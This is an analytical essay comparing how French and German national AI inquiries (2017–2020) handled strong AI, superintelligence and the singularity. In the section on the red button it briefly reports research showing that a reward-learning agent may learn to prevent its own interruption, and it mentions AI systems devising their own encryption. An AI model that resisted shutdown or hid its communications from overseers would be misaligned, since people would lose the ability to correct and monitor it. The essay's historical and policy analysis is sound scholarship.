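# How French and German national AI inquiries treated strong AI and the singularity, 2017–2020

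## What were the two inquiries, and what do strong AI, superintelligence and the singularity mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that people use intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a text or playing chess. France and Germany each held a national inquiry into it between 2017 and 2020. In France, the prime minister gave the job to one member of parliament, the mathematician Cédric Villani, who finished in six months. The German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*), a temporary body of members of parliament and outside experts that advises the legislature. The commission took two years. Both inquiries dealt mostly with topics such as data, research, jobs and health care. At the time, newspapers and popular books were also discussing whether machines might one day match or exceed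 people at everything, and what would then become of humanity. The terms used in that debate were "strong AI", "superintelligence" and "the singularity", and different people used them to mean rather different things.

### The Villani mission

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe wanted advice on a French and European strategy for AI. Villani was an obvious choice because he held a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and had just entered the National Assembly for the president's party. In such cases, Article LO 144 of the electoral code lets a deputy work for the government for up to six months without giving up the seat. The decrees that make these appointments are very short. A later prime minister, Michel Barnier, used a single sentence in the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 décembre 2024 chargeant une députée d’une mission temporaire* (2024) to send a deputy to look for savings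 in simpler administration.

Cédric Villani's mission was first planned to last three months, according to *Intelligence artificielle le député LREM et mathématicien Cédric Villani chargé d'une mission*, an article in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. Villani later said that four months had become six because the subject was so complex, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), the minutes of a parliamentary hearing on 5 April 2018. The mission officially ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018, exactly the six-month legal maximum.

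Villani (2018) thanked a full-time team of seven in the foreword to his report but counted six at the April hearing. The seventh may be the team's assistant, whom the closing pages list with the others. Four of the six came from the Conseil national du numérique, a council that advises the government on digital policy. The other two were Marc Schoenauer, a machine-learning researcher at Inria, the national computing institute, and Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer from the defence procurement agency.

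Their report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence"), runs to some 230 pages. Its six parts cover data and industrial policy, research, work, ecology, ethics and inclusion, and most of them end with a piece of science fiction. Five annexes each cover one sector. The report was not binding, but it was very close to the government. Gérard Longuet, the senator who chaired OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices, described the mission as a "commande gouvernementale", a government order, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017). Villani was OPECST's first vice-president, but he did this work for the prime minister. He presented the report in March 2018 at an event that President Emmanuel Macron closed by announcing the national AI strategy.

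### The study commission

The German inquiry grew out of a May 2018 agreement between the governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) to propose a commission on AI to the Bundestag before the summer recess (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018). The same paper calls for Germany to take over leadership in innovation ("Innovationsführerschaft"). So the commission, too, started from a wish to compete, though its formal brief was wider. According to the official English summary of its report, it was to examine AI and its social, economic and ecological effects closely and make joint recommendations to lawmakers (Bundestag, 2020).

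Sources give different dates for the commission's creation. The official summary and a university notice, MIRMI's *The AI-Study Commission published its final report*, give 26 June 2018, but 28 June is the better date. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, a press release from the SPD's parliamentary group, Bartol (2018) announced on 28 June that the Bundestag had set up the commission "today" by a joint resolution of the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the liberal FDP and the Left. The 26th is probably the date on the printed motion. The same four groups also proposed a sister commission on vocational training, and their text, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), is dated 26 June. That day was a Tuesday, and the full Bundestag normally sits from Wednesday to Friday.

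The commission first met on 27 September 2018, as Röspel (2018) announced in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*. Its 38 members, 19 from the Bundestag and 19 experts, split into six project groups: business; government; health; work, education and research; mobility; and media. Each group wrote its own report, and a general report covered shared topics such as data, law, ethics and the meaning of "AI". Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled extracts for trade-union readers, counted 94 meetings of the commission and its groups. Because of the pandemic, the commission held later meetings by video and cancelled a planned trip to Russia and Finland. The final report appeared on 28 October 2020 as a Bundestag paper of about 800 pages. Like Villani's, its recommendations are not binding, but they are addressed to parliament rather than the head of government.

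### What the format does to the text

Villani and his colleagues were a small team with one name on the cover, so they could set a subject aside in a sentence or print a short story. The report records no disagreement among them. They also had a deadline, because the government was preparing its strategy while they wrote. Villani explained in the foreword that he had written to advise the government "avec l'action et l'efficacité en ligne de mire", with action and effectiveness in view, and he promised a version for a wider audience that would say more about the field's history, hopes and mysteries. Questions that led to no measure the state could take were a low priority in the first version.

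The commission had to negotiate, and members who could not accept a passage could attach a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*). Schröder and Röspel counted 71 of these, along with 6 replies. Fourteen members, all from the Christian Democrats or the expert bench, dissented even from the summary's chapter on data. René Röspel, who led the SPD's members, said in a press release on publication day that the 38 members had debated, analysed and "manchmal auch gestritten", sometimes also quarrelled (Röspel 2020, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*).

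A statement about the far future of AI in the French report is the view of a few people, possibly of one. In the German report, it is wording that members from rival parties, engineers, ethicists and a trade unionist all accepted, so a cautious phrase may mean that they agreed on caution or only that they agreed on the phrase. Omissions from the German report are harder to interpret, because the inquiry's six project groups followed ordinary policy fields, and a subject like superintelligence, which belongs to no ministry, could appear only in the general report.

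Both inquiries declined to define AI. Villani told the April hearing that his definition had shifted during the mission, until he concluded that a clear one was impossible and not worth looking for. The commission "deliberately refrained" from defining AI, according to its summary, and offered a clarification of the term instead.

### Where the words come from

The idea behind the singularity is older than the name. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument is conditional, and critics can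 question whether anyone will ever build the first such machine and whether each round of improvement makes the next easier or harder.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the term "singularity" in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity. Vinge used the word for the point beyond which our models of the human future break down, and he expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and predicted the singularity for 2045, by which time he thought people would be merging with their machines.

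Any one of these versions could fail without the others failing. If computing power stops growing exponentially, Kurzweil's predicted date loses its support. Good's argument might still hold, since it requires only a machine that is good enough at designing machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more interested in what a superintelligence could bring about than in the moment it would appear. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field, and he expressly left open whether it would have conscious experience. Bostrom is also the main source of the term existential risk, which he defined in 2002 as, roughly, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

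The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Weak AI was the claim that computer programs are useful tools for studying the mind. Strong AI was the claim that a computer with the right program actually has a mind and literally understands things. Neither term originally described how much a machine can do. Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by their shapes and pass out answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer that runs the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

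Engineers and policy writers later used the two labels to describe levels of ability. Weak AI came to mean a system for one delimited task. Kreowski and Krieger, writing for FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, describe it as the effort to simulate single achievements for which people use their intelligence. Strong AI came to mean a machine able to match or outperform humans in all fields. Both inquiries broadly used the words in these senses, and the German commission chose to study "weak" systems because they were the ones in use or realistically in prospect. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a clearer term for much the same thing as strong AI. It means AI able to do most intellectual tasks a human can do, with no claim about consciousness. The German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025) reports that AGI has increasingly replaced "strong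 AI" as the name of the goal, although AGI has no generally accepted definition.

### How "strong AI" slides

The older meaning of "strong AI" remained in some use. One example is Park (2017), *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“*, the written answers that Enno Park, of the association Cyborgs e.V., gave to a Bundestag committee in March 2017, about fifteen months before the study commission existed. Park warned that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a system that acts flexibly, of its own accord and with consciousness, and he explained that such a system is called "strong AI". In the next sentence he wrote that "strong AI", or a superintelligence superior to humans, could not be ruled out but was far from inevitable. A little later he described strong AI as "universal" and as the only kind of AI for which an IQ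 test would make sense. In his answer on regulation, he wrote that it could arise in any country and that no national law could prevent it.

Within a few pages, the label "strong AI" covers consciousness, breadth of ability and a development that governments might want to stop. Park drew no false conclusion from this, but he called it an open philosophical question whether a simulated brain could attain intelligence and consciousness, or whether it would need a body and a social environment like a growing child's. A reader who firmly doubts that a machine without a body could be conscious could easily conclude that there will be no strong AI, because strong AI is conscious AI. Since strong AI is also the kind that would outdo us at everything, the same reader could then wrongly conclude that nobody need worry about being outdone.

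The last step fails because the meaning of "strong AI" has changed during the argument. Whether a machine has experiences and what it can accomplish are separate questions. Park himself noted that software already surpassed people at tasks such as finding mathematical proofs, and he did not suppose that this software was conscious. Searle's argument does not support the sceptic either, because it assumes that the man in the Chinese room answers perfectly. Someone who accepts Searle's argument can still expect Good's intelligence explosion, since a machine needs only skill at design to redesign itself.

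Villani came close to the same conflation at the April hearing. He warned of a future in which technology dictates people's actions, and said the cause would be human thoughtlessness and people's skill at fighting with new weapons, not "une IA devenue consciente" (an AI that had become conscious) that saw the destruction of humanity as a condition of its own well-being. His warning left out a third possibility, that a very capable machine could pursue a harmful aim without being conscious.

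## What had French and German public bodies said about strong AI before the two reports?

When Villani's mission began in September 2017, OPECST had already published a report that discussed the singularity at some length and mostly dismissed it. The Bundestag's record on AI went back to the 1980s but concerned factories and hospitals. The German text that mattered most for the study commission came from the federal government in November 2018, seven weeks after the commission first met.

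### A report to demystify AI

In February 2016 the French Senate's economic affairs committee asked OPECST for a study of AI. Two weeks later AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. OPECST gave the study to Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator. The 2017 elections left them little more than six months to do the work, and they called their report exploratory. They interviewed researchers, held a day of public hearings at the Senate, and visited Google's headquarters and DARPA, the American defence research agency. Villani later named their report as one of his starting points.

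De Ganay and Gillot (2017), in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, wanted AI to be controlled, useful and demystified, and they gave the myths a good deal of attention. They thought AI had entered public debate in the wrong way, through an open letter of January 2015 in which some 700 people, mostly scientists and company heads, warned of its potential dangers. They found it striking that "aucun argument sérieux" (no serious argument) supported the warning, and believed it had still fed irrational fears. A second letter, in July 2015, called for a ban on killer robots, which they thought added to the confusion.

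Their judgement of the first letter is hard to defend, because the organisers did give reasons, though a reader may find them weak. The Future of Life Institute, the American charity that organised the letter, published it with a paper on research priorities, including how people can keep control of very capable systems.

In their summary, De Ganay and Gillot treat public fear of AI first of all as an obstacle to AI research. They wrote that catastrophist images of AI had put researchers under a fairly strong "contrainte d'acceptabilité sociale", a pressure to be acceptable to society. They blamed science-fiction films and alarmist journalism for these images.

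### What they said about the singularity

De Ganay and Gillot defined the singularity as the passage from weak to strong AI. This differs from what Good and Vinge meant, although they quote Good's passage on the intelligence explosion in a footnote. Good's argument depends on machines that can design better machines. Under de Ganay and Gillot's definition, the question is whether a machine can become like a human mind, so any doubt about that counts as a doubt about the singularity.

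They wrote in their summary that an imminent superintelligence "relève du fantasme" (belongs to fantasy) in the short and medium term, and that the threat was not certain in the long term. One heading in the body of the report states that the singularity may be a long-term risk, but the next calls it a dystopian prophecy that science cannot demonstrate. The passage under the second heading opens more cautiously than either heading. They wrote there that "nier la possibilité d'une IA forte n'a pas de sens" (it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible), but that it is just as unreasonable to say whether it is imminent or when it will arrive.

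That agnostic position is reasonable, but it does not support the summary, because if nobody can know the date, nobody can know that it lies beyond the medium term. They cite Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who said only that the date is impossible to predict. They also cite Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who warned that strong AI might arrive sooner than expected, yet they kept the word "fantasy".

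Most of the discussion consists of such remarks. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, thought human-like machines were still far off, because a machine would first have to perceive itself, sense its surroundings and draw meaning from a continuous flow of information. He said machines lacked a sense of what their actions meant, not technique. The sociologist Dominique Cardon called the idea of strong AI anthropomorphic. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist, objected to the claim that AlphaGo had beaten a man, since a hundred engineers were behind the machine. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had asked in a 2016 article why anyone should expect a sudden break, and he attributed many of the disaster scenarios to people who did not know the field's current limits. Greg Corrado of Google said "augmented intelligence" was a better name for the technology.

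De Ganay and Gillot met people who took the risk seriously, Armstrong and his director Nick Bostrom. In the pages on the singularity, Armstrong gets one sentence and Bostrom gets a footnote with the title of *Superintelligence*. Neither man's reasons for worrying appear. De Ganay and Gillot called Kurzweil the main propagator of "ce risque existentiel" (this existential risk) and found his senior post at Google perplexing. He is a poor example of someone worried about the risk, because he looks forward to the singularity. Their own footnote lists human immortality by 2042 among his forecasts. A reader new to the subject could easily conclude that anyone who worries about superintelligence must share Kurzweil's timetable.

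They also argued on philosophical grounds that catastrophists overlook emotion, the intelligence of the body, and the fact that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation. They described computationalism, the theory that thinking is a kind of rule-governed computing, and sided with its critics, above all Searle. They read his Chinese room thought experiment as an argument that artificial intelligence can only ever be weak.

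This does not fit de Ganay and Gillot's statement that it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible, because Searle denied exactly that in his own sense of the term. They switched between his sense and the engineers' within a few pages, much as Enno Park did in the answers he sent to a Bundestag committee that same month.

Some of de Ganay and Gillot's evidence has aged. AlphaGo, they pointed out, could not talk or tell a cat from a dog, which any beginner at Go can do. That was a fair point about one program in 2017, but the contrast no longer holds for general-purpose models. They were also persuaded that people and machines complement each other. François Taddéi, who directed an interdisciplinary research centre in Paris, told them that at chess a team of human and machine beats either one alone. Today's chess programs gain little from a human partner. De Ganay and Gillot mentioned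 two results that pointed the other way, but drew no conclusion from either. Google researchers had found that two AI systems, trained to protect their communications, worked out forms of encryption that nobody had taught them. Google's translation system, according to another study, seemed to have developed an internal language of its own.

### Transhumanism

Transhumanism is a movement that hopes to improve human nature through science and technology, and some of its followers expect people to become virtually immortal. De Ganay and Gillot discussed it in the same chapter as the singularity and criticised it more harshly. They traced its vocabulary to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin in 1951 and the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957, likened the movement to a religion, and called Kurzweil its main prophet. They rejected the aim of ending suffering and death as close to a denial of human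 nature. Chatila told them that such talk was ideology that served to erase the difference between the human and the non-human.

They concluded that all this was a matter of chimeras and smokescreens that keep people from asking the relevant questions. They also warned that people could, in the short term, ignore problems that AI might really cause because they would mistake them for science fiction. They did not say how to tell such problems from science fiction. The chapter puts the hope of immortality beside the fear of losing control, which makes the fear easy to dismiss along with the hope.

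### The red button

Outside that chapter, de Ganay and Gillot gave serious attention to one question from the debate about advanced AI, how to stop a machine. They described a study that Thierry Berthier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Olivier Kempf had begun in 2016, about a military crisis in which AI systems go wrong. Ganascia, a Paris computer scientist, published a book against the singularity in 2017, and the scenario does not depend on a singularity. The three researchers assumed that the systems have no will to harm and do not understand what they are doing, and gave them only abilities that existed or were under development, for instance in DARPA's programmes. The danger comes from a chain of human choices and automatic mechanisms, each harmless on its own.

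The other example was the "red button" that Google was developing. A program that learns by collecting rewards for finishing a task collects less whenever someone interrupts it, so it may learn to prevent interruptions. The research looked for ways to train such programs so that they have no reason to do this. De Ganay and Gillot credited it to Google, but Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote the paper on safely interruptible agents with Stuart Armstrong. De Ganay and Gillot had also printed Armstrong's warning about timing without following it up.

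They went on to recommend emergency stops in their second proposal, with red buttons, "réels ou virtuels" (real or virtual), that can deactivate AI systems and robots. They recognized that stopping a system abruptly can have serious and unforeseeable consequences, so an operator may have to choose quickly between the harm of letting it run and the harm of switching it off. Chatila thought the red button was a good thing but came too late. He wanted people to monitor a system's state constantly and catch any deviation before trouble starts.

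Chatila also led the ethics initiative of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, which had published draft principles in December 2016. One chapter deals with the safety of artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. De Ganay and Gillot summarised it under the heading "La sécurité" and wrote of systems that may become dangerous as they become more capable, without using either term.

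### What they recommended

None of de Ganay and Gillot's fifteen proposals mentions strong AI, superintelligence or the singularity in its title. The first warns against heavy legal constraints on research. In explaining it, they refused to make extensive use of the precautionary principle, which would have let the state limit AI research in advance. Under the charter in the second, people would be told whether they are dealing with a machine. The charter would not favour legal personality for robots. The fourth would create a national institute for the ethics of AI to lead public debate.

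The last proposal comes closest to the catastrophist debate, calling for vigilance about "usages spectaculaires et alarmistes" (sensational and alarmist uses) of the concept of AI. Another asks for publicity campaigns, a trade fair and educational television programmes. On superintelligence, they proposed to work on what the public hears but did not propose any study of the long-term risk, which they had left open.

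Two other French documents from 2017 contain less about strong AI. The government launched France IA in January to mobilise researchers and companies, and a national plan followed in March. Strong AI was at most marginal to the initiative. De Ganay and Gillot complained that France IA might divide research money among narrow specialities. The data protection authority, the CNIL, published its report on the ethics of algorithms in December, while Villani's team was at work. The report is about how people can stay in charge of systems that sort, recommend and decide. It focuses mainly on bias and diluted responsibility. In the preface, the authority's president called the arrival of a hostile robot consciousness one of the myths about AI.

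### Expert systems in the Bundestag

The German parliament came to AI through technology assessment, the organised study of how new technologies are likely to affect society. According to *History of TA in the German Bundestag*, by the parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), in the 1970s widespread scepticism replaced an earlier faith in technology, and members debated how such assessment could support their work. A study commission on the subject began work in May 1985, and a second followed in the next parliament. The first had to inform the Bundestag about the main technical developments that would require political decisions, and to examine their effects on the economy, the environment, and democratic and social life.

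At that time AI mostly meant expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as rules and apply them to a case, for instance to suggest a diagnosis. One of the commissions ordered an expert opinion, *Expertensysteme und industrielle Facharbeit*, on how such systems might change the qualifications that skilled factory workers need. According to its summary, reasonably firm empirical findings did not yet exist. The second commission's 101-page report on the subject, the German Bundestag's *Chancen und Risiken des Einsatzes von Expertensystemen in Produktion und Medizin* (1990), covers the opportunities and risks of expert systems in production and medicine. The boom was already over by then. The sociological paper *Soziale Dynamik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* dates the commercial take-off of AI in West Germany to the 1980s and its crisis to the end of that decade. It argues that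 promises about what AI will be able to do have driven the field in every phase.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten* (2021), Christian Vater and Eckhard Geitz reviewed forty years of these reports. They found that the reports emerged in the 1980s together with parliamentary technology assessment, and that AI appeared in them early on. They also found that recent reports give members of parliament fewer concrete recommendations than older ones did, and so put less weight on parliament's claim to help shape technology.

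Vater and Geitz offered this as a first overview of the whole series of commissions on information technology. It shows that the AI commission of 2018 had predecessors, but it is too general to show that the commission was timid about any one subject. To judge by the work on expert systems, these commissions were used to asking how a given tool would affect workers, patients and firms. That kind of inquiry is awkward to apply to a machine that nobody has built and that would belong to no particular workplace.

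### The government chooses "weak" AI

Park's written answers of March 2017 had raised the possibility of strong AI with a Bundestag committee, but only as one witness's opinion. The federal government took an official position on 15 November 2018, when it presented its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), prepared jointly by the ministries for research, economic affairs and labour. In a box between the foreword and the summary, the government concedes that there is no generally valid definition of AI, then sorts AI researchers into two groups. "Strong" AI means that systems match or exceed human intellectual capabilities. "Weak" AI uses methods from mathematics and computer science to solve specific problems, and its systems can optimise themselves. The government orients its strategy to the second approach, in which it includes five fields: automated proof, knowledge-based systems,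 pattern recognition, robotics, and interaction between people and machines.

This definition does not involve consciousness, so it avoids the confusion in the French report. But in the government's sense, a system that handles many kinds of task without matching people at all of them is neither strong nor weak. The general-purpose language models that spread a few years later were systems of this kind.

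The strategy gives a thin reason for choosing weak AI. The government wants to use AI to solve specific problems, and weak AI is by definition the kind that does this. The motive is clear from the rest of the strategy. Ministers wanted to help companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, turn research into products, and they planned to spend about three billion euros on this by 2025. In February 2019 the German Federal Government had to defend the strategy against 72 questions from the Greens, who were in opposition. It replied in *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2019) that the focus served to reach the strategy's goals by 2025 with the money available, and to shape a use of AI centred on people and the common good. This reply defended the priorities as a whole. The government did not have to defend its choice of weak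 AI in particular, because none of the questions concerned strong AI. Its answers on risks dealt with discrimination, privacy and the danger that people become mere objects of automated decisions.

In another answer in the same document, the government told the Greens that it had not ranked the fields in which AI might be applied because AI was developing too fast for reliable predictions and a ranking would only narrow the options. By that reasoning, it should also have hesitated to set strong AI aside without saying how likely it was. Probably nobody in the ministries read the box as a forecast. It defines what the money is for, and that makes sense as a spending decision, since a government can fund pattern recognition in factories without holding any view about superintelligence. The box is misleading only if later readers take it as a finding that strong AI is not coming.

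### What was settled when each inquiry wrote

De Ganay and Gillot had put their position in writing six months before Villani began. They held that strong AI was possible in principle, that no one could know when it would arrive, that the idea of its imminence was a fantasy, and that the state should deal with nearer risks and calm the public. A parliamentary office's view did not bind Villani's mission, which worked for the prime minister, so the question of long-term risk was still open.

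In its AI strategy, the German government had chosen to fund weak AI and had not said whether strong AI was possible or dangerous. The commission was free to take up both questions, though its CDU/CSU and SPD members could hardly treat the choice of weak AI as open without questioning their own government, whose ministers had adopted the strategy. In the foreword to the strategy, the government expected the commission to support it with recommendations, but it also scheduled the next revision for the beginning of 2020, and the commission did not publish its report until that October.

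## What did the Villani mission say about strong AI, the singularity and existential threats?

The Villani mission said very little about strong AI, the singularity or existential threats. Villani's team started from de Ganay and Gillot's report, which had discussed the singularity for pages, but gave these ideas only a phrase in the introduction, part of a sentence at the start of the chapter on ethics, and a paragraph in a separate booklet. The table of contents has well over a hundred headings, and none of them mentions strong AI, superintelligence, the singularity or existential risk.

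The mission said little about these subjects, but in different places it called ideas mythical, speculative or unlikely in the near future. These are different judgements, and a person could hold one of them without the others.

### "The myth of the Singularity"

Villani began his introduction by describing AI as a programme with an ambitious goal, to understand human cognition and reproduce it. Something close to strong AI therefore appears in the first paragraph as the discipline's founding ambition. He said that AI had always developed alongside the wildest and most frightening imaginings, which had shaped how both researchers and the public saw the field. He thought that fiction sometimes guides the long-term goals of research, and suggested that this alliance between fiction and science was probably the essence of what people call AI.

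The singularity comes up on the next page, where he wrote that new applications such as translation, driverless cars and cancer detection feed new stories and new fears about, among other things, the omnipotence of AI and the "mythe de la Singularité et du transhumanisme" (myth of the Singularity and transhumanism). He did not define the singularity there, name anyone who had argued for it, or give a reason for thinking it false. "Myth" can mean a falsehood or a story that a community lives by. The second meaning fits at least as well here, because the passage comes straight after a page on the power of stories, though most readers probably took the first.

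The French and English versions differ in the next sentence. The French version states that the people who develop AI have widely taken up these "représentations" in recent years. It ends "et participent à en forger les contours" (and help to shape its outlines), and the grammar leaves open whether the developers or the representations do the shaping. The English version, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018), omits the remark about shaping and describes some of the most prominent actors in the AI landscape as endorsing and promoting "these views". The French sentence therefore describes a whole profession that has adopted a set of stories that may affect what it builds, while the English one describes a few famous people spreading opinions.

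The translators also made the English report more contemptuous than the French one Villani gave the prime minister by translating "imaginaires" as "fantasies". The French word refers to the images and stories that a group shares, and does not imply that they are true or false.

Both versions then turn to Silicon Valley, which Villani wrote that many people in Europe see as a state of mind to copy. He said California's dominance "dans les discours et dans les têtes" (in talk and in people's heads) encourages technological determinism, the idea that technology has one path and nobody can choose another. He argued that if private companies abroad think up the future of AI, France and Europe can only join late. As signs that this was already happening, he cited an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry, and the use by France's domestic intelligence service of software from Palantir,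 an American company he described as linked to the CIA.

He did not explain the link between the singularity and determinism, but it is easy to reconstruct. If machines will overtake people on a date predictable from a curve, as Kurzweil thought, a government has nothing to decide. That view conflicts with the aim stated in the report's title, which is to give AI a meaning and, in French, also a direction.

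Villani's objection to Kurzweil's forecast is fair. It does not apply to Good's argument, which is conditional, and it applies least to people who warn about superintelligence, since they usually do so because they think choices matter. If, as Villani assumed, stories about all-powerful machines influence what the richest companies try to build, then a government needs to know what those companies are trying to build and what would follow if they succeeded. Villani did not pursue this. He only traced the idea to its promoters, and where an idea comes from does not settle whether it is true.

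### Everyday algorithms

The Villani report mentions existential threats at the opening of Part 5, on ethics. Villani wrote that public debate had turned to the undesirable effects of AI and had centred on the algorithms of daily life, "loin des considérations purement spéculatives" (far from purely speculative considerations) about existential threats to humanity. These algorithms arrange news feeds, steer purchases and set training programmes at the gym. The report prints the sentence about public debate a second time, in large type beside the text.

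This sentence makes better sense as a decision about what the chapter would cover than as a description of where other people's attention had gone, which is how it is worded. He named two of those people, the researcher Kate Crawford and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had spent 2017 pointing out that algorithms do not treat everyone equally and that their bias affects access to information, jobs and credit. The description is doubtful because De Ganay and Gillot had complained a year earlier that alarm about AI's dangers was distorting the public debate, and Longuet, opening a hearing in December 2017, spoke of questions that ranged from the power of the big American platforms to transhumanism.

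The mission had good reason to start with present harms, some of which had already been measured. Villani mentioned Google's advertising system, which was more likely to show women offers of less well-paid jobs, and crime-prediction software that sent more surveillance into poor Black neighbourhoods. The team also had only six months, and the government was waiting for proposals.

The word "speculative" is harder to defend, because the mission did not apply it consistently. The future of work was at least as uncertain. Villani told the parliamentary office in December that nobody could honestly say whether AI would bring mass unemployment or an economic recovery, and in April he called the part on jobs the vaguest of his report's six. The mission responded to that uncertainty by proposing a public laboratory to study how work is changing and experiments with the workers most exposed to automation.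 The report also concedes that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, at least in public, but Villani proposed a permanent observatory for them. So the mission cannot have ruled out existential threats because of uncertainty alone.

Villani also admitted in Part 5 that "nous sommes incapables aujourd'hui" (we are unable today) to guarantee in advance how a learning system will behave, which bears on the question he had just put aside. With older software, a programmer writes the rules and can say afterwards which rule produced a decision. A deep neural network learns hundreds of thousands or even millions of parameters from examples, and nobody can follow a single decision through them. Formal certification was still a research topic, so Villani proposed inspecting systems after the event. Sworn auditors would test a recruitment site, for example, by sending it large numbers of invented CVs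 from men and women with the same careers. He warned that a company might show the inspectors a different version from the one in use, as carmakers had done in emissions tests.

These are sensible precautions for a lender or an employer. They would be much less reassuring for a system so capable that its first serious mistake could not be corrected. Researchers who worry about such systems start from the same inability to guarantee behaviour in advance. Villani did not make this connection, but he wanted more research on explaining what learning systems do, modelled on a DARPA programme, and that would help in both cases.

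Villani recommended a national ethics committee for digital technology and AI, modelled on the one France has had for the life sciences since 1983. He suggested that the two committees could give joint opinions on transhumanism, which the introduction lists next to the singularity, and on biohacking and the use of AI on health data. His examples do not include machines more capable than people.

### What staying in control meant

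One section of Part 5, titled "Comment garder la main ?" ("How Do We Stay in Control?" in the English version), is about weapons and about police, judges and soldiers who rely on predictions. It does not cover machines that resist their makers, which a reader of Bostrom would expect from the title.

The Villani mission's argument starts with risk management. Cheap computing and huge amounts of data let organisations predict more, and so act before something happens. Banks, for example, estimate who will default. Villani's government example was Australia, whose customs service had since 2013 used an IBM system to combine passenger files, intelligence data and social data found online into risk profiles of foreign travellers. Police forces were using similar methods to identify streets where crime was likely, or people likely to become offenders or victims.

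Villani relied most on a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The journalists found that it overestimated the risk for Black defendants about twice as often as for white ones. Villani was equally interested in how such a score affects the judge. A judge can follow the score without effort, but has to study the file and justify the decision to release someone the program rates as dangerous. He thought that judges and police officers would have an interest in gradually conforming to whatever the software treats as normal, and that their individual responsibility might erode. He also acknowledged that software does not get tired, while judges release fewer people late in the day.

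To prevent this, he returned to a 1978 French law that forbids basing decisions about a person's conduct solely on automated processing. He wanted it to be possible to hold a human responsible at every point in the reasoning. He also asked whether there are fields where human judgement, however fallible, should never give way to a machine, and said that if so, the state should immediately start thinking about how to protect them.

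This account explains how people could lose control without a conscious or rebellious machine. They give it up a little at a time because following the system is easier than arguing with it. The mechanism doesn't depend on the system being narrow, and a more capable system would be harder to argue with. Villani could have connected this account to the questions about strong AI, but applied it only to courts and police stations.

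Villani recalled that France had opened the international discussion of lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, at the United Nations body on certain conventional weapons. Autonomy was hard to define, so he proposed a scale like the one for cars, which runs from level 0, fully manual, to level 5, where the car copes as well as a human driver. Missile defences and remotely piloted aircraft would not count as lethal autonomous weapons. At the top of the scale would be a machine with a human-like ability to deal with any situation, which would require a technological breakthrough that had not happened and that many experts thought "encore lointaine et peu crédible" (still remote and hardly credible). He observed that this top level was the one the public seemed to worry about, and argued that a scale would help calm the debate.

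The report's pages on control come closest to a forecast about strong AI in a bracketed remark, attributed to unnamed experts, about a machine that can handle any situation as a person would. Apart from its setting, such a machine is strong AI. Villani recognised that weapons could be dangerous without that ability. He warned that anyone trained in AI could turn civilian components into improvised weapons, because once an algorithm can detect something and trigger a response on a computer, making that response physical adds no complexity. He therefore proposed an observatory modelled on the one for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He also suggested periodic reviews of weapons that go on learning, and means of destroying them remotely or aborting a mission. These last measures revived De Ganay and Gillot's red button, but only for weapons. None of the proposals was meant to make France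 give up its advanced capabilities before an agreement was reached.

Villani also applied the phrase "garder la main" to international competition. Presenting the report on 5 April 2018, he said it was up to France and Europe to "garder la main en tant que nation, continent" (keep the upper hand as a nation, a continent) in a field where the United States and China had moved first. The phrase therefore covered both a judge who must not defer to software and a country that must not depend on foreign firms, and neither use treated a machine as the opponent.

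### Strong AI in the booklet

The Villani mission's clearest statement on the subject is in *What is artificial intelligence?* (2018), a short explanatory text that accompanied its report. The mission used weak and strong AI in the engineers' senses, as levels of ability, and left consciousness out. To show how narrow weak AI is, it pointed out that a program trained to tell cats from dogs will answer "cat" or "dog" when shown a human face.

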